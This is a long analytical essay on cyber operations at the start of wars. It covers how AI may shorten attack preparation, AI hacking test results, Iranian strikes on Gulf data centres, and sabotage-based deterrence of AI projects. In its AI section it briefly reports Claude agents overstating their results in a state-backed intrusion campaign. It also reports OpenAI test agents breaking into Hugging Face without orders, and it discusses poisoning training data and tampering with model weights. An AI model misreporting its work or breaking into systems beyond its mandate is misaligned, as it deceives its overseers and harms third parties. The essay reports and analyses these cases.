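Other wars began without any cyber attack known to have made a difference. Azerbaijan opened its 2020 offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh with artillery, rockets and drones. India began its brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025 with missiles and air strikes. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on cameras and communications towers, blinding part of Israel's border defences. Hacking the cameras might have served the same purpose, but explosives were enough. Secret cyber operations may have played some part in these openings, but the attackers achieved surprise without any visible cyber success.

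### The argument for striking first

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argued that cyber weapons could push a serious crisis into war. Most of these weapons depend on a weakness that the defender could fix. In a crisis, defenders search their networks and install updates, so an attacker that waits may lose its access. Each side knows that the other faces the same pressure. Because a cyber attack kills few people or none, attacking first may look fairly safe. The argument depends more on whether leaders believe the attack would work than on whether it actually would.

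Others argue that cyber attacks relieve pressure because they give leaders an alternative to bombing. Healey and Jervis accept that this has been true in quieter times. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence. In surveys by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

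A simple model shows what the two views disagree about. Suppose a government has access to an enemy network that would be worth B to it in a war, and it thinks the chance of war is q. If it waits, the access will survive until the war starts with probability s. If it attacks now and war was not otherwise coming, it pays a cost C, because it has wasted the access and may have provoked the enemy. Attacking now is better if

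qB − (1 − q)C > qsB

which is the same as

q / (1 − q) > C / (B(1 − s))

Let s be one half. If the harm from an unnecessary attack would be ten times the value of the access, the government should strike first only if it thinks the chance of war is above 95%. If the harm would be only a tenth of that value, a 17% chance of war is enough. So a government that believes cyber attacks are safe has more reason to launch one early in a crisis. Healey and Jervis likewise warned that confidence in cyber attacks as a way to relieve pressure can itself make a crisis more dangerous.

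Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, doubted that a first cyber strike would be worth much, because the victim would still have its army and could fight back while engineers restored the power. His objection is strong against an attacker that plans to win through hacking alone, but much weaker against one with bombers or tanks ready to exploit the confusion.

### The theories in 2022 and 2026

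In January 2022, Healey predicted that Russia would open any invasion of Ukraine with cyber attacks. He was right about the timing, as the wipers and the Viasat hack showed. But there is no sign that Russia invaded because it feared losing its access to Ukrainian networks. It had been massing troops for months, and the hackers followed the army's timetable.

Russia also didn't behave as if it had to use its access to Ukrainian targets or lose it. Its January wiper attack revealed some of its methods six weeks before they would have been most useful. Kostyuk and Gartzke think Russia probably had access to more targets than it damaged and often preferred to keep gathering intelligence. The pressure to use access before losing it is weaker when the same access can provide intelligence throughout a war.

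The pressure-release view was wrong about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, a senior Biden administration official suggested that Russia might choose a large cyber and disinformation campaign instead of invading. Russia attacked Ukrainian networks in January and February 2022 and then invaded. But the view was right about countries outside the war. The Viasat hack cut off customers across the European Union, and no NATO member responded with force.

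In 2026, American officials said that cyber operations had come before or alongside the first strikes in Venezuela and Iran. If they are right, this supports the claim that cyber attacks are most useful at the very start of a war, but not the claim that they push countries into war, because the US government had decided to attack before it launched those operations. It also chose the hour of the Iran strikes to catch Khamenei.

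The United States used a cyber attack to avoid bombing Iran in 2019 but, by its own account, used cyber attacks to help bomb it in 2026. Leaders' earlier decisions mattered more than the technology. Neither Russia's attack nor the American one in 2026 fully tests Healey and Jervis's theory, because both countries planned attacks on weaker ones. The theory is most worrying for a crisis between two strong states, such as the United States and China, in which neither wants war but each fears the other will strike first.

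The claim that cyber attacks work best in short surprise attacks has held up better. Bateman observes that even the best armed forces seem to have had their greatest cyber successes in narrow operations. The evidence from 2026 fits this, although most of it comes from officials on the attacking side. In a long war, the attacker has to keep finding new ways in because the defender learns from each attack, and missiles can still do the defender far more damage than cyber attacks.

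### What a cyber attack predicts

Riedl and Runge (2025), in *Cyber Threats and Crisis Early Warning*, matched a European database of cyber incidents with records of physical conflict. In any given country, 99.76% of days had no recorded cyber attack on the state. This makes an attack sound like a rare and alarming event. But across the 169 countries in the data, the remaining 0.24% comes to

169 × 365 × 0.0024 ≈ 150

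country-days with an attack every year. New wars between states are far rarer, so nearly all of these attacks must be false alarms for anyone who treats them as a sign of invasion. The dataset that CSIS used points the same way, with 113 Russian cyber incidents against rivals between 2000 and 2020. Russia invaded neighbours twice in those years, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

Riedl and Runge found that cyber attacks on Ukraine cluster in time, with a correlation of about 0.4 between the number in one week and the number in the next. This helps a little in predicting more cyber attacks, but it does not show that war is coming. The large spike in early 2022 coincided with the start of the invasion, so weekly totals would have given little or no warning.

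The records are also unreliable. When Riedl and Runge tried to match incidents across three public databases by start date alone, they found no matches. One database attributes a February 2021 attack on Ukrainian government websites to Russia, while another lists the attacker as undetermined.

Spying is an even weaker sign of coming war than disruption is. Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that Russia and Ukraine were spying on each other's networks long before a full-scale war looked likely. The wiper attacks of 23 February 2022 were far more alarming, mainly because more than 150,000 Russian troops were already near the border.

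## How AI changes the preparation of a cyber opening

The hackers who wiped Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion had been inside one victim's network for two months. A cyber attack may do its damage in minutes, but most of the work comes earlier, and AI could shorten that work.

### The stages of an operation

An attacker learns about the target, gets in, spreads through the network, prepares the disruption, waits, and triggers it. These stages overlap and repeat because an attacker who gets into one computer usually finds there is much more to learn.

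Learning about the target means working out who runs the system, what equipment they use and whose accounts can reach it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says Volt Typhoon's operators do this at length before they break in and keep studying the network afterwards. Breaking in may take minutes if the owner has left a known flaw unfixed, and months otherwise. The first computer is seldom the one that matters, so the attacker then has to spread to the machines that run a radar or a substation. The hackers who cut power in western Ukraine in December 2015 had been in the electricity companies' networks for at least six months.

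Building the software that does the damage can take longer than any other stage. A wiper, which erases data, works on almost any office computer, but software that makes one specific generator fail requires detailed knowledge of that generator and usually a similar machine to test on. Attackers may then wait hours or years before triggering the software. The attack itself is quick. Most of the Viasat modems, for example, failed within 45 minutes.

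These months of preparation are a main reason states break into networks in peacetime. A crisis may last only a few weeks, so a government that needs seven months to prepare an attack has to begin before it knows whether there will be a crisis. It also has to keep its access while the network's owners replace equipment, change passwords and install updates. An attacker with a 5% chance each month of losing access to a network has a 54% chance of still having it after a year and 29% after two. A state that wants to be confident of having one working attack therefore needs to prepare several, and needs people to maintain them.

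### Nitro Zeus

In the early years of the Obama administration, the United States prepared an attack of this kind on Iran under the code name Nitro Zeus. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) describes a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. White House officials thought there was a good chance that Israel would bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the fighting.

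At its height, the planning for Nitro Zeus involved thousands of military and intelligence staff and cost tens of millions of dollars. American hackers placed implants, or hidden software, in Iranian networks that could monitor Iran's activity or, if the president ordered it, attack. Intelligence agencies also had a narrower plan to use a computer worm to destroy the electronics at Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The US government shelved Nitro Zeus after the 2015 nuclear deal took effect.

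Participants described the plan to the makers of a documentary film, and the New York Times confirmed its outlines in separate interviews, though the White House and the Pentagon declined to comment. The plan's existence is therefore fairly well established, but outsiders cannot judge how well the attack would have worked. The planners themselves had only a sketchy knowledge of how Iran's networks were connected, and they warned that a power grid is easier to turn off than to restart.

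An Iranian engineer who found one of these implants in 2012 would have had good reason to expect an American attack, but the United States did not bomb Iran until 2025. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the old access still worked by then.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that spent years inside American infrastructure networks, seems to be making similar preparations. The US cyber-security agency said the group wanted to be ready to attack "in the event of a major crisis or conflict" (CISA, 2024).

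The latest official assessment is vaguer. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contains the statement prepared for the Senate on 18 March by Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. She said that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to break into American networks to collect intelligence, make money and "create options for future disruption". She called China and Russia the most persistent threats but didn't mention Volt Typhoon. The written assessment doesn't mention it either, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks.

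Leaving out the campaign does not withdraw the earlier judgement. Gabbard also praised President Trump's diplomacy with Xi Jinping, so the government may have preferred not to accuse China by name, but that is a guess.

The campaign has continued in any case. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that Black Lotus Labs, part of the American telecoms company Lumen, found that Volt Typhoon has been hiding its operations since late 2023 behind short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices. The group could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and it used each one for about four hours on average before cleaning up. The lab has notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms firms, defence contractors and water, energy and rail organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following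 US crackdown*, cites sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

This is a company's research, not an official finding, and the lab says its count is incomplete. But it suggests that breaking up such networks has limited value, because an attacker that can replace its devices in two minutes will probably survive losing some of them. The FBI disrupted an earlier Volt Typhoon network in early 2024, and the group then relied more heavily on the new one. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked devices against key industries and federal agencies for years.

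### Access for spying and access for attack

A defender who finds an intruder usually can't tell whether it came to spy or to attack, because both jobs need the same access. A spy and a saboteur in an electricity company both have to get in, obtain passwords, map the network and stay hidden, and their work may differ only in a few commands on the last day. The intruder may not have decided which to do, and the American implants in Iran would have served either purpose.

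The choice of target is often a better clue to an intruder's purpose than the software. A water company has few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder who stays in its network for years is probably not there to spy. The target is a much less useful clue when a network is worth both spying on and disrupting. An intruder in a telephone network could listen to conversations or block military orders, and an air-defence network is worth watching in peacetime as well as disabling in war.

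Lohn suggests that AI might make an attacker's intentions slightly easier to read. If the attacker leaves an AI agent in a network, the defender could capture it, run it in an isolated test system and see what would make it do damage. But the attacker could probably send new instructions or swap the agent for a more aggressive one. So although a harmless result would be good evidence of what the agent had been doing, it wouldn't reliably predict what the attacker will do next.

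### If months become days

Cyberattacks now take months to prepare, which helps defenders. Lohn argues that if AI cut this to days or weeks, a state could wait until it needed access to a target before trying to get it. It would have less reason to plant destructive tools in peacetime, and the defender would get less warning. Hackers might be able to prepare an attack in time for an invasion or even a missile strike that leaders had only just decided on. A state that could easily replace lost access would also feel less pressure to use it before losing it, although AI might make it lose access sooner.

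States would still break into networks in peacetime to gather intelligence, and they could still turn most of that access into a means of attack. But a defender that had cleared every intruder out of its networks could no longer assume it was safe for the next few months.

But Lohn also points out that a campaign stays slow if any part of it does. The table below shows this with invented times for an attack on a power company. In this example, AI makes every stage ten times faster except building and testing the effect, where the attacker still has to obtain equipment like the company's and try the software on it.

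| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the target | 60 days | 6 days |
| Getting in | 30 days | 3 days |
| Spreading | 45 days | 4.5 days |
| Building and testing the effect | 90 days | 90 days |
| Total before the attack is ready | 225 days | 103.5 days |

The operation as a whole is only about 2.2 times faster. If AI cannot shorten a share s of the original time and makes the rest k times faster, the overall speed-up is

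1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is 90/225, or 0.4, because the building stage takes 90 of the 225 days. Even if the other stages took no time, the operation would be only 2.5 times faster. If AI sped up every stage tenfold, including building, the attack would be ready in 22.5 days.

The defender loses more warning if the slow stage happens outside its network. An attacker can build and test the effect at home, where the defender can't see it, although the attacker may need an earlier spying operation to learn which equipment to buy. Getting in and spreading leave traces in the defender's network, and those stages shrink from 75 days to 7.5. The attacker still has to start more than three months ahead, but the defender has only about a week to notice.

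If a defender had a 2% chance each day of discovering an intruder, it would have a 78% chance of doing so over 75 days, but only a 14% chance over 7.5 days. But moving faster may make the intruder easier to notice. If it raised the daily chance to 10%, the chance of discovery over 7.5 days would be 55%. Lohn therefore expects some attackers to move more slowly than they could.

The slow part of preparing a cyber attack may be a human decision. Leaders will probably want to keep control over whether to attack, and departments with different interests take time to agree. Defenders can also slow an attacker, for example by requiring a person to approve any command that would delete important files or encrypt a whole disk. This is less convenient, but it adds a delay that a faster AI cannot remove by itself.

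An attacker that doesn't need to hit a specific target can make many attempts instead of working faster. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being ready on the chosen day, 20 independent attempts against different towns' utilities have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. That could help a state that wants to cause panic, but it would do little for a state that needs one particular radar to be off when its bombers arrive.

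### Whether human labour is the limit

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, expect AI to change more than Lohn does. They argue that cyber weapons have achieved little in war because of the limits of their human operators. Analysts can study only so many targets, and a team can run only so many campaigns at once and needs time to replace the tools it has used. If AI agents could damage systems faster than the victim restored them, effects that are now temporary would in practice become permanent.

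The argument is strongest for replacing tools and access once they have been used, which Russia seems to have done too slowly in 2022. Nitro Zeus also needed thousands of people, and AI could presumably do much of their work. But more labour would still have left the planners partly unsure how Iran's grid would behave, because they could not test the attack on the real grid without revealing the plan.

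Bahrami and colleagues themselves cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's theory that an attacker who gains in one of speed, intensity or control usually loses some of the other two. An attack that AI prepares in a week might therefore be less powerful, or less predictable, than one that took a year. The paper's lead authors also work for companies that sell security technology, so their more dramatic conclusions call for some caution.

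### What AI systems can do so far

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With the same computing budget, a model from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps and one from February 2026 averaged 9.8. In April 2026, with a larger budget, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

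The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded ministry would be harder to break into. In a separate simulation of industrial equipment, models released up to February 2026 completed fewer than two of seven steps on average. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

A person could finish the company-network exercise in a few working days, while real operations have taken months. Much of that extra time is spent learning things nobody has written down, staying hidden and waiting for an opportunity. The test results are therefore good evidence that AI can do much of the hands-on work of breaking into a network and spreading through it, but weaker evidence that it can prepare a whole wartime operation in days.

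In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

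Attackers who get better at exploiting flaws can break in faster, even if they use only known flaws. A large gain in finding new flaws would also help them against targets that had installed every available patch.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months. That helps a software company that can update its products every week, but many power companies would need longer.

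The best-documented case of a state using AI agents in an intrusion is from September 2025. In a report that November, Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude's reports sometimes overstated its results, for example by listing passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its work.

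The campaign's purpose was to collect intelligence. Gabbard's example to the Senate was an August 2025 extortion scheme in which the attackers used an AI tool to steal data from governments, health services and others. Bahrami and colleagues say that state-sponsored hackers already use AI from reconnaissance to sustained access. There is still little public evidence that AI agents have prepared a destructive attack for the start of a war, although armed forces would have good reason to hide such preparations.

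### Finding and installing repairs

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers use them. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that do this without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used software. The competing systems found 54 and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per repair.

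But a repair doesn't protect a vulnerable machine until its owner installs it. Lohn notes that installing repairs has often taken much longer than writing them. Owners have reason to hesitate, because an update may require a restart, slow the system down or break something else. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many other industries. Operators of power stations and water systems have even more reason to hesitate, because their equipment may have to run for months without stopping.

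When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible software flaws the model had found. Many of those discoveries were very recent, so the figure is a poor guide to how many flaws developers would eventually repair. But it shows how quickly AI can produce more work than developers and system owners can handle.

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that, over a year, organisations fully repaired only about 54% of known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and the median time was 32 days. Attackers often use such flaws to get in, and they can be much faster. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes an experiment by two Israeli researchers, Nahman Khayet and Efi Weiss, whose AI system turned public notices about flaws into working attacks. It succeeded with 14 flaws, many of them in 15 to 30 minutes, for about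 a dollar each. Skilled analysts had often needed weeks to do the same work.

Suppose an attacker used to need 21 days to build an attack from a published security patch, and the system's owner installs the patch 32 days after its release. Once the attack is ready, the attacker has 11 days to use it before the patch is installed. If AI cuts the 21 days to one, the attacker has 31 days, nearly three times as long, without finding any new flaws. The owner could remove nearly all of that advantage by installing patches within a day or two, but only if it could do so safely.

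Lohn therefore thinks AI could help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them faster. An AI system with details of an organisation's equipment could predict which updates would cause trouble, so staff could install the others at once. Small utilities would probably gain most, because they have few security staff and many routine tasks, while large software companies already employ skilled people to do this work.

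Defenders have another advantage once an intruder is inside. They can run a powerful AI system on their own machines and give it as much data as they like. An attacker has to run a smaller model on computers it has hijacked, or send data to and from a distant server and risk being detected. For the next few years, AI will probably help attackers most against old, rarely updated equipment, which includes much of the infrastructure an enemy would want to disrupt at the start of a war.

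### Who sent the intruder

Investigators identify hackers partly by their habits, such as the tools they reuse and the mistakes they make. AI removes some of these clues. Lohn points out that if Russian and Chinese hackers ask the same model to write a program, the program is poor evidence of which group was responsible. Either group could also ask the model to imitate the other.

Much of the other evidence would remain. Investigators could still trace servers, intercept commanders' messages, follow stolen data and ask who had a motive. AI could help them compare this evidence faster, perhaps within days rather than months. But *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* warns that governments relying too much on automated assessments in a fast-moving crisis may blame the wrong party.

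Hackers who use a company's AI model also leave records on its servers, and Anthropic uncovered the 2025 campaign by monitoring the use of its own model. Hackers who run a model on their own machines leave no such records with an AI company. A government that found AI agents in its networks would therefore have to find out whether any AI company had records of the agents and would share those records in time.

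In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without orders from any government.

Suppose similar agents had instead got into a Taiwanese port's network during a large Chinese naval exercise. Taiwan's government would have found a skilled and persistent intruder in the kind of place where it expected China to attack. It would probably have blamed Beijing, and in most cases like this it would be right. A test by an American company would have seemed a much less likely explanation.

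OpenAI could have corrected the mistake by sharing its records, but only if it had noticed what its agents were doing and said so quickly. Correcting it would have been even harder if the agents had broken into a Chinese port. Investigators in Beijing might have traced them to an American company that also works for the Pentagon, and the company's claim that the attack was an accident would have sounded much like a cover story.

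## Attacks on data centres and AI projects as a first move

Britain began its war with Germany in August 1914 by cutting German telegraph cables, because German orders, news and diplomacy depended on them. An army that uses AI also depends on cables, as well as computers, electricity, cooling, satellites, chips, data and AI models.

The best target depends on whether the attacker wants to stop an enemy from using AI or from building it. A developer trains a large model over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that anyone with a copy can run on other machines. Wrecking a training run would not affect an army on the first day of a war, because the army would be using models its suppliers had finished long before. Cutting the army off from the machines that run those models could disrupt its operations within minutes.

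### What military AI depends on

The table covers attacks without explosives. Published recovery times are scarce, so most of these are rough estimates.

| What AI needs | Attack without explosives | Recovery | Do civilians share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Wipers, stolen administrator accounts | Hours to weeks, if backups survive | Usually, since armed forces rent commercial cloud services |
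| Power | Hacking the grid or a substation | Hours, or months if a transformer fails | Yes |
| Cooling | Hacking the computers that control pumps and chillers | Hours to days | Yes, in a shared data centre |
| Network links | Cutting cables, hacking routers | Minutes if traffic can take another route, weeks for an undersea repair | Yes |
| Satellites | Jamming, hacking ground equipment | Immediate once jamming stops, weeks if users need new modems | Often |
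| Chips | Tampering before delivery, blocking supplies | Months | Yes |
| Model weights | Deletion, tampering, theft | Hours from a clean copy, but nobody can undo a theft | Often, though military versions may be separate |
| Training data | Planting false or misleading examples | Weeks or months, because the developer has to find them and retrain | Often, since much of it comes from the internet |

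In the first hours of a war, the most attractive target is probably the network links. A data centre may be well guarded and on another continent, but troops still need a connection to it, and an attacker can cut or jam that connection when it chooses. Data cables and satellite links may therefore be the closest modern equivalent of the telegraph cable as a target. Attacking them works only against AI that runs remotely, so a drone with an onboard model would keep flying.

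In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) asked experts how an adversary would most likely attack NATO's AI. They expected it to blind sensors, confuse the software with misleading information, damage undersea cables and spy on suppliers' laboratories. They also thought that people, who fall for fake emails and trust software too much, were more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. These are expert opinions rather than a record of attacks, but they suggest that an attacker would not necessarily start with the data centre.

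Cooling is a weak point inside the data centre. According to Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, a rack of AI servers can draw 100 kilowatts or more, nearly all of which turns into heat. Suppose such a rack and its coolant absorb 920 kilojoules for each degree they warm up. If the cooling stopped, the temperature would rise by

100 / 920 ≈ 0.11 °C per second

or about 6.5 °C a minute, so the servers would have to shut down within minutes. Batteries and diesel generators can cover a power cut for much longer. But an automatic shutdown also protects the chips, and staff could restart them once the pumps were working, unless the hackers had disabled the protection as well.

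Poisoned training data is badly suited to a surprise attack. The attacker has to plant it before training begins, perhaps years before a war, and can't be sure that the developer will use it or that the flaw it creates in the model will survive later training. Like other access gained in advance, it might be useless by the time the attacker needs it.

### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against public cloud computing, and calls it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose.

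RUSI places the strikes before sunrise, but AWS's first notice, quoted by 404 Media, gives a time of about 4:30 a.m. US Pacific time for one of the sites, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. By AWS's timing, Iran hit that site about 30 hours after the first bombs fell on Tehran. The strikes were physical attacks made in retaliation, not a quiet opening move, but they are still the best evidence so far of what happens when data centres fail in a war.

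About 60 AWS services went down. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists disruption to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into zones, separate sites that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because the UAE cloud region lost two of its three zones at once.

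Those plans treat failures as mostly independent. If each zone had a 0.1% chance of being out of action on a given day, the chance of losing at least two of the three would be about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

or roughly one day in 900 years. The calculation fails if a single cause can stop several zones, and an attacker is such a cause. Hackers might not need to reach each building either. If the zones shared a management system, one intrusion could stop them all, much as one intrusion disabled Viasat's modems across Europe.

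Physical repairs were slow. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that on 30 April neither the UAE nor the Bahrain region could support customers' applications. Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that on 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline. But AWS said that most customers had their services running again in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

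### Iran's target lists

In March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, named about 30 sites in the Middle East as "new targets". Euronews reported that the sites belonged to companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. On 31 March the Guards themselves threatened 18 companies, including Apple, Boeing, Tesla and the bank JP Morgan. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Guards set a deadline of 8 p.m. the next day and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces.

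Iran carried out only part of this threat, and some of its claims are doubtful. An Iranian drone struck an AWS site in Bahrain on 1 April, according to a Financial Times report relayed by NDTV. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) says Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there. The Guards said they hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day, but Dubai's government called the report false, according to China Daily (2026). In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, but there was no confirmation on AWS's status page, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Iran also threatened Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the UAE, but Clancy and Naugle found that Iran had not carried out that threat.

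Nobody has shown that the strikes hurt the American military. It runs some of its work, including its use of Anthropic's Claude, on AWS, but Kahn found no public information on whether the March strikes affected that work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings held any military computing. More plausible aims were to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupt daily life and warn anyone supporting the American campaign.

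An attacker who doesn't know what a data centre's computers are doing also faces a legal problem. A data centre that serves both an army and the public can be a lawful target, but only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians, which such an attacker can hardly judge. A cyber attack would raise the same problem and could also cause outages in countries outside the war.

Iran's data centres came under attack too. The Jerusalem Post reported that an apparent cyber attack disrupted Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays much of Iran's military, on 10 March, and that a strike hit the bank's data centre the next day. No public evidence links the two, though the sequence looks like a quiet attack followed by a loud one. Online banking was already down when the missile hit, so the strike's immediate effect is hard to separate from that of the apparent cyber attack. In April a strike damaged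 a data centre at Sharif University in Tehran that supports Iran's AI platform, according to state media reports cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

### What the strikes suggest about quieter attacks

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of a data centre's chillers could take it fully offline, so a saboteur wouldn't have to reach the servers. Computers control the chillers, so hackers could try to do this too. An outage caused by hacking would probably last days instead of months, because the buildings and machines would be intact. *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), an opinion article in Dawn, notes that damaged transformers and cooling equipment can take months to replace.

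A hacker who wanted a lasting effect would therefore have to break expensive equipment or destroy the backups. But a short outage that did less harm to civilians could be a better way to support an air raid.

A quiet attack would also take longer to explain publicly than a drone strike. AWS at first said that "objects" had hit a data centre and caused "sparks and fire". The Stack found that the company confirmed drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported the disruption, though AWS may have known much sooner. The cause of a failed pump or a corrupted file would be much less certain.

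### Deterrence by sabotage

Iran attacked data centres in a war that had already begun. A government might also attack one before any war, to stop a rival from completing a more powerful AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs a research organisation called the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

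Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it alone might keep control of it and dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival and would try to disable the project first. AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so a state that expected this would have little reason to race ahead. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

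Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation. A state begins with espionage to learn what to target. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with weights or data, make chips fail more often, or degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. The state could then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations. Next come physical strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

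The lower rungs of the escalation ladder are non-kinetic, and each lets a rival act without starting an open war. But deterrence also requires the victim to know that sabotage is possible and to fear more of it. An attack the victim never detects might delay one project without deterring the next.

### How much delay Stuxnet caused

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to the Stuxnet attack on Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant's centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Stuxnet changed their speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings, so for months the breakdowns seemed to come from poor parts or careless staff.

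Estimates of the delay vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US government internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka examined international inspectors' data and found that Iran's ability to enrich uranium grew during the attacks.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, out of nearly 9,000. That is about 11% of the machines. If all of them had been in use and replacing the broken ones had taken a year, Iran would have lost

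0.11 × 52 ≈ 6 weeks

of production. A delay of two years is plausible only if Stuxnet also made Iran much slower to install and start new machines. It may have done so, but the officials who gave the higher estimate also had reason to think well of their own operation. Several months is a more cautious guess.

A delay of several months could help a saboteur more in AI than it did at Natanz. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that a lead of several months in AI might bring a massive strategic advantage. But a state that caused one delay would soon need another, and the victim would be looking for the next attack.

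### The main objections

Sabotage can deter only projects that rivals know about. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is stable only if states can see into each other's projects and easily interfere with them. They think both conditions probably hold now, because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, also argued in 2025 that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

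Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was obeying the rules. Such spying could reveal a company's plans and test results, but it is less useful for judging what the next model will be able to do, since the developers often don't know that themselves.

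A government could also bury its computers or spread them out. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building this way could take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and rock wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. These objections are persuasive for the largest training sites but weaker for running a finished model, which can take far fewer machines. Spreading a training run over many sites would make it harder to bomb, but the sites would have to exchange a great deal of data, and the links between them would become targets.

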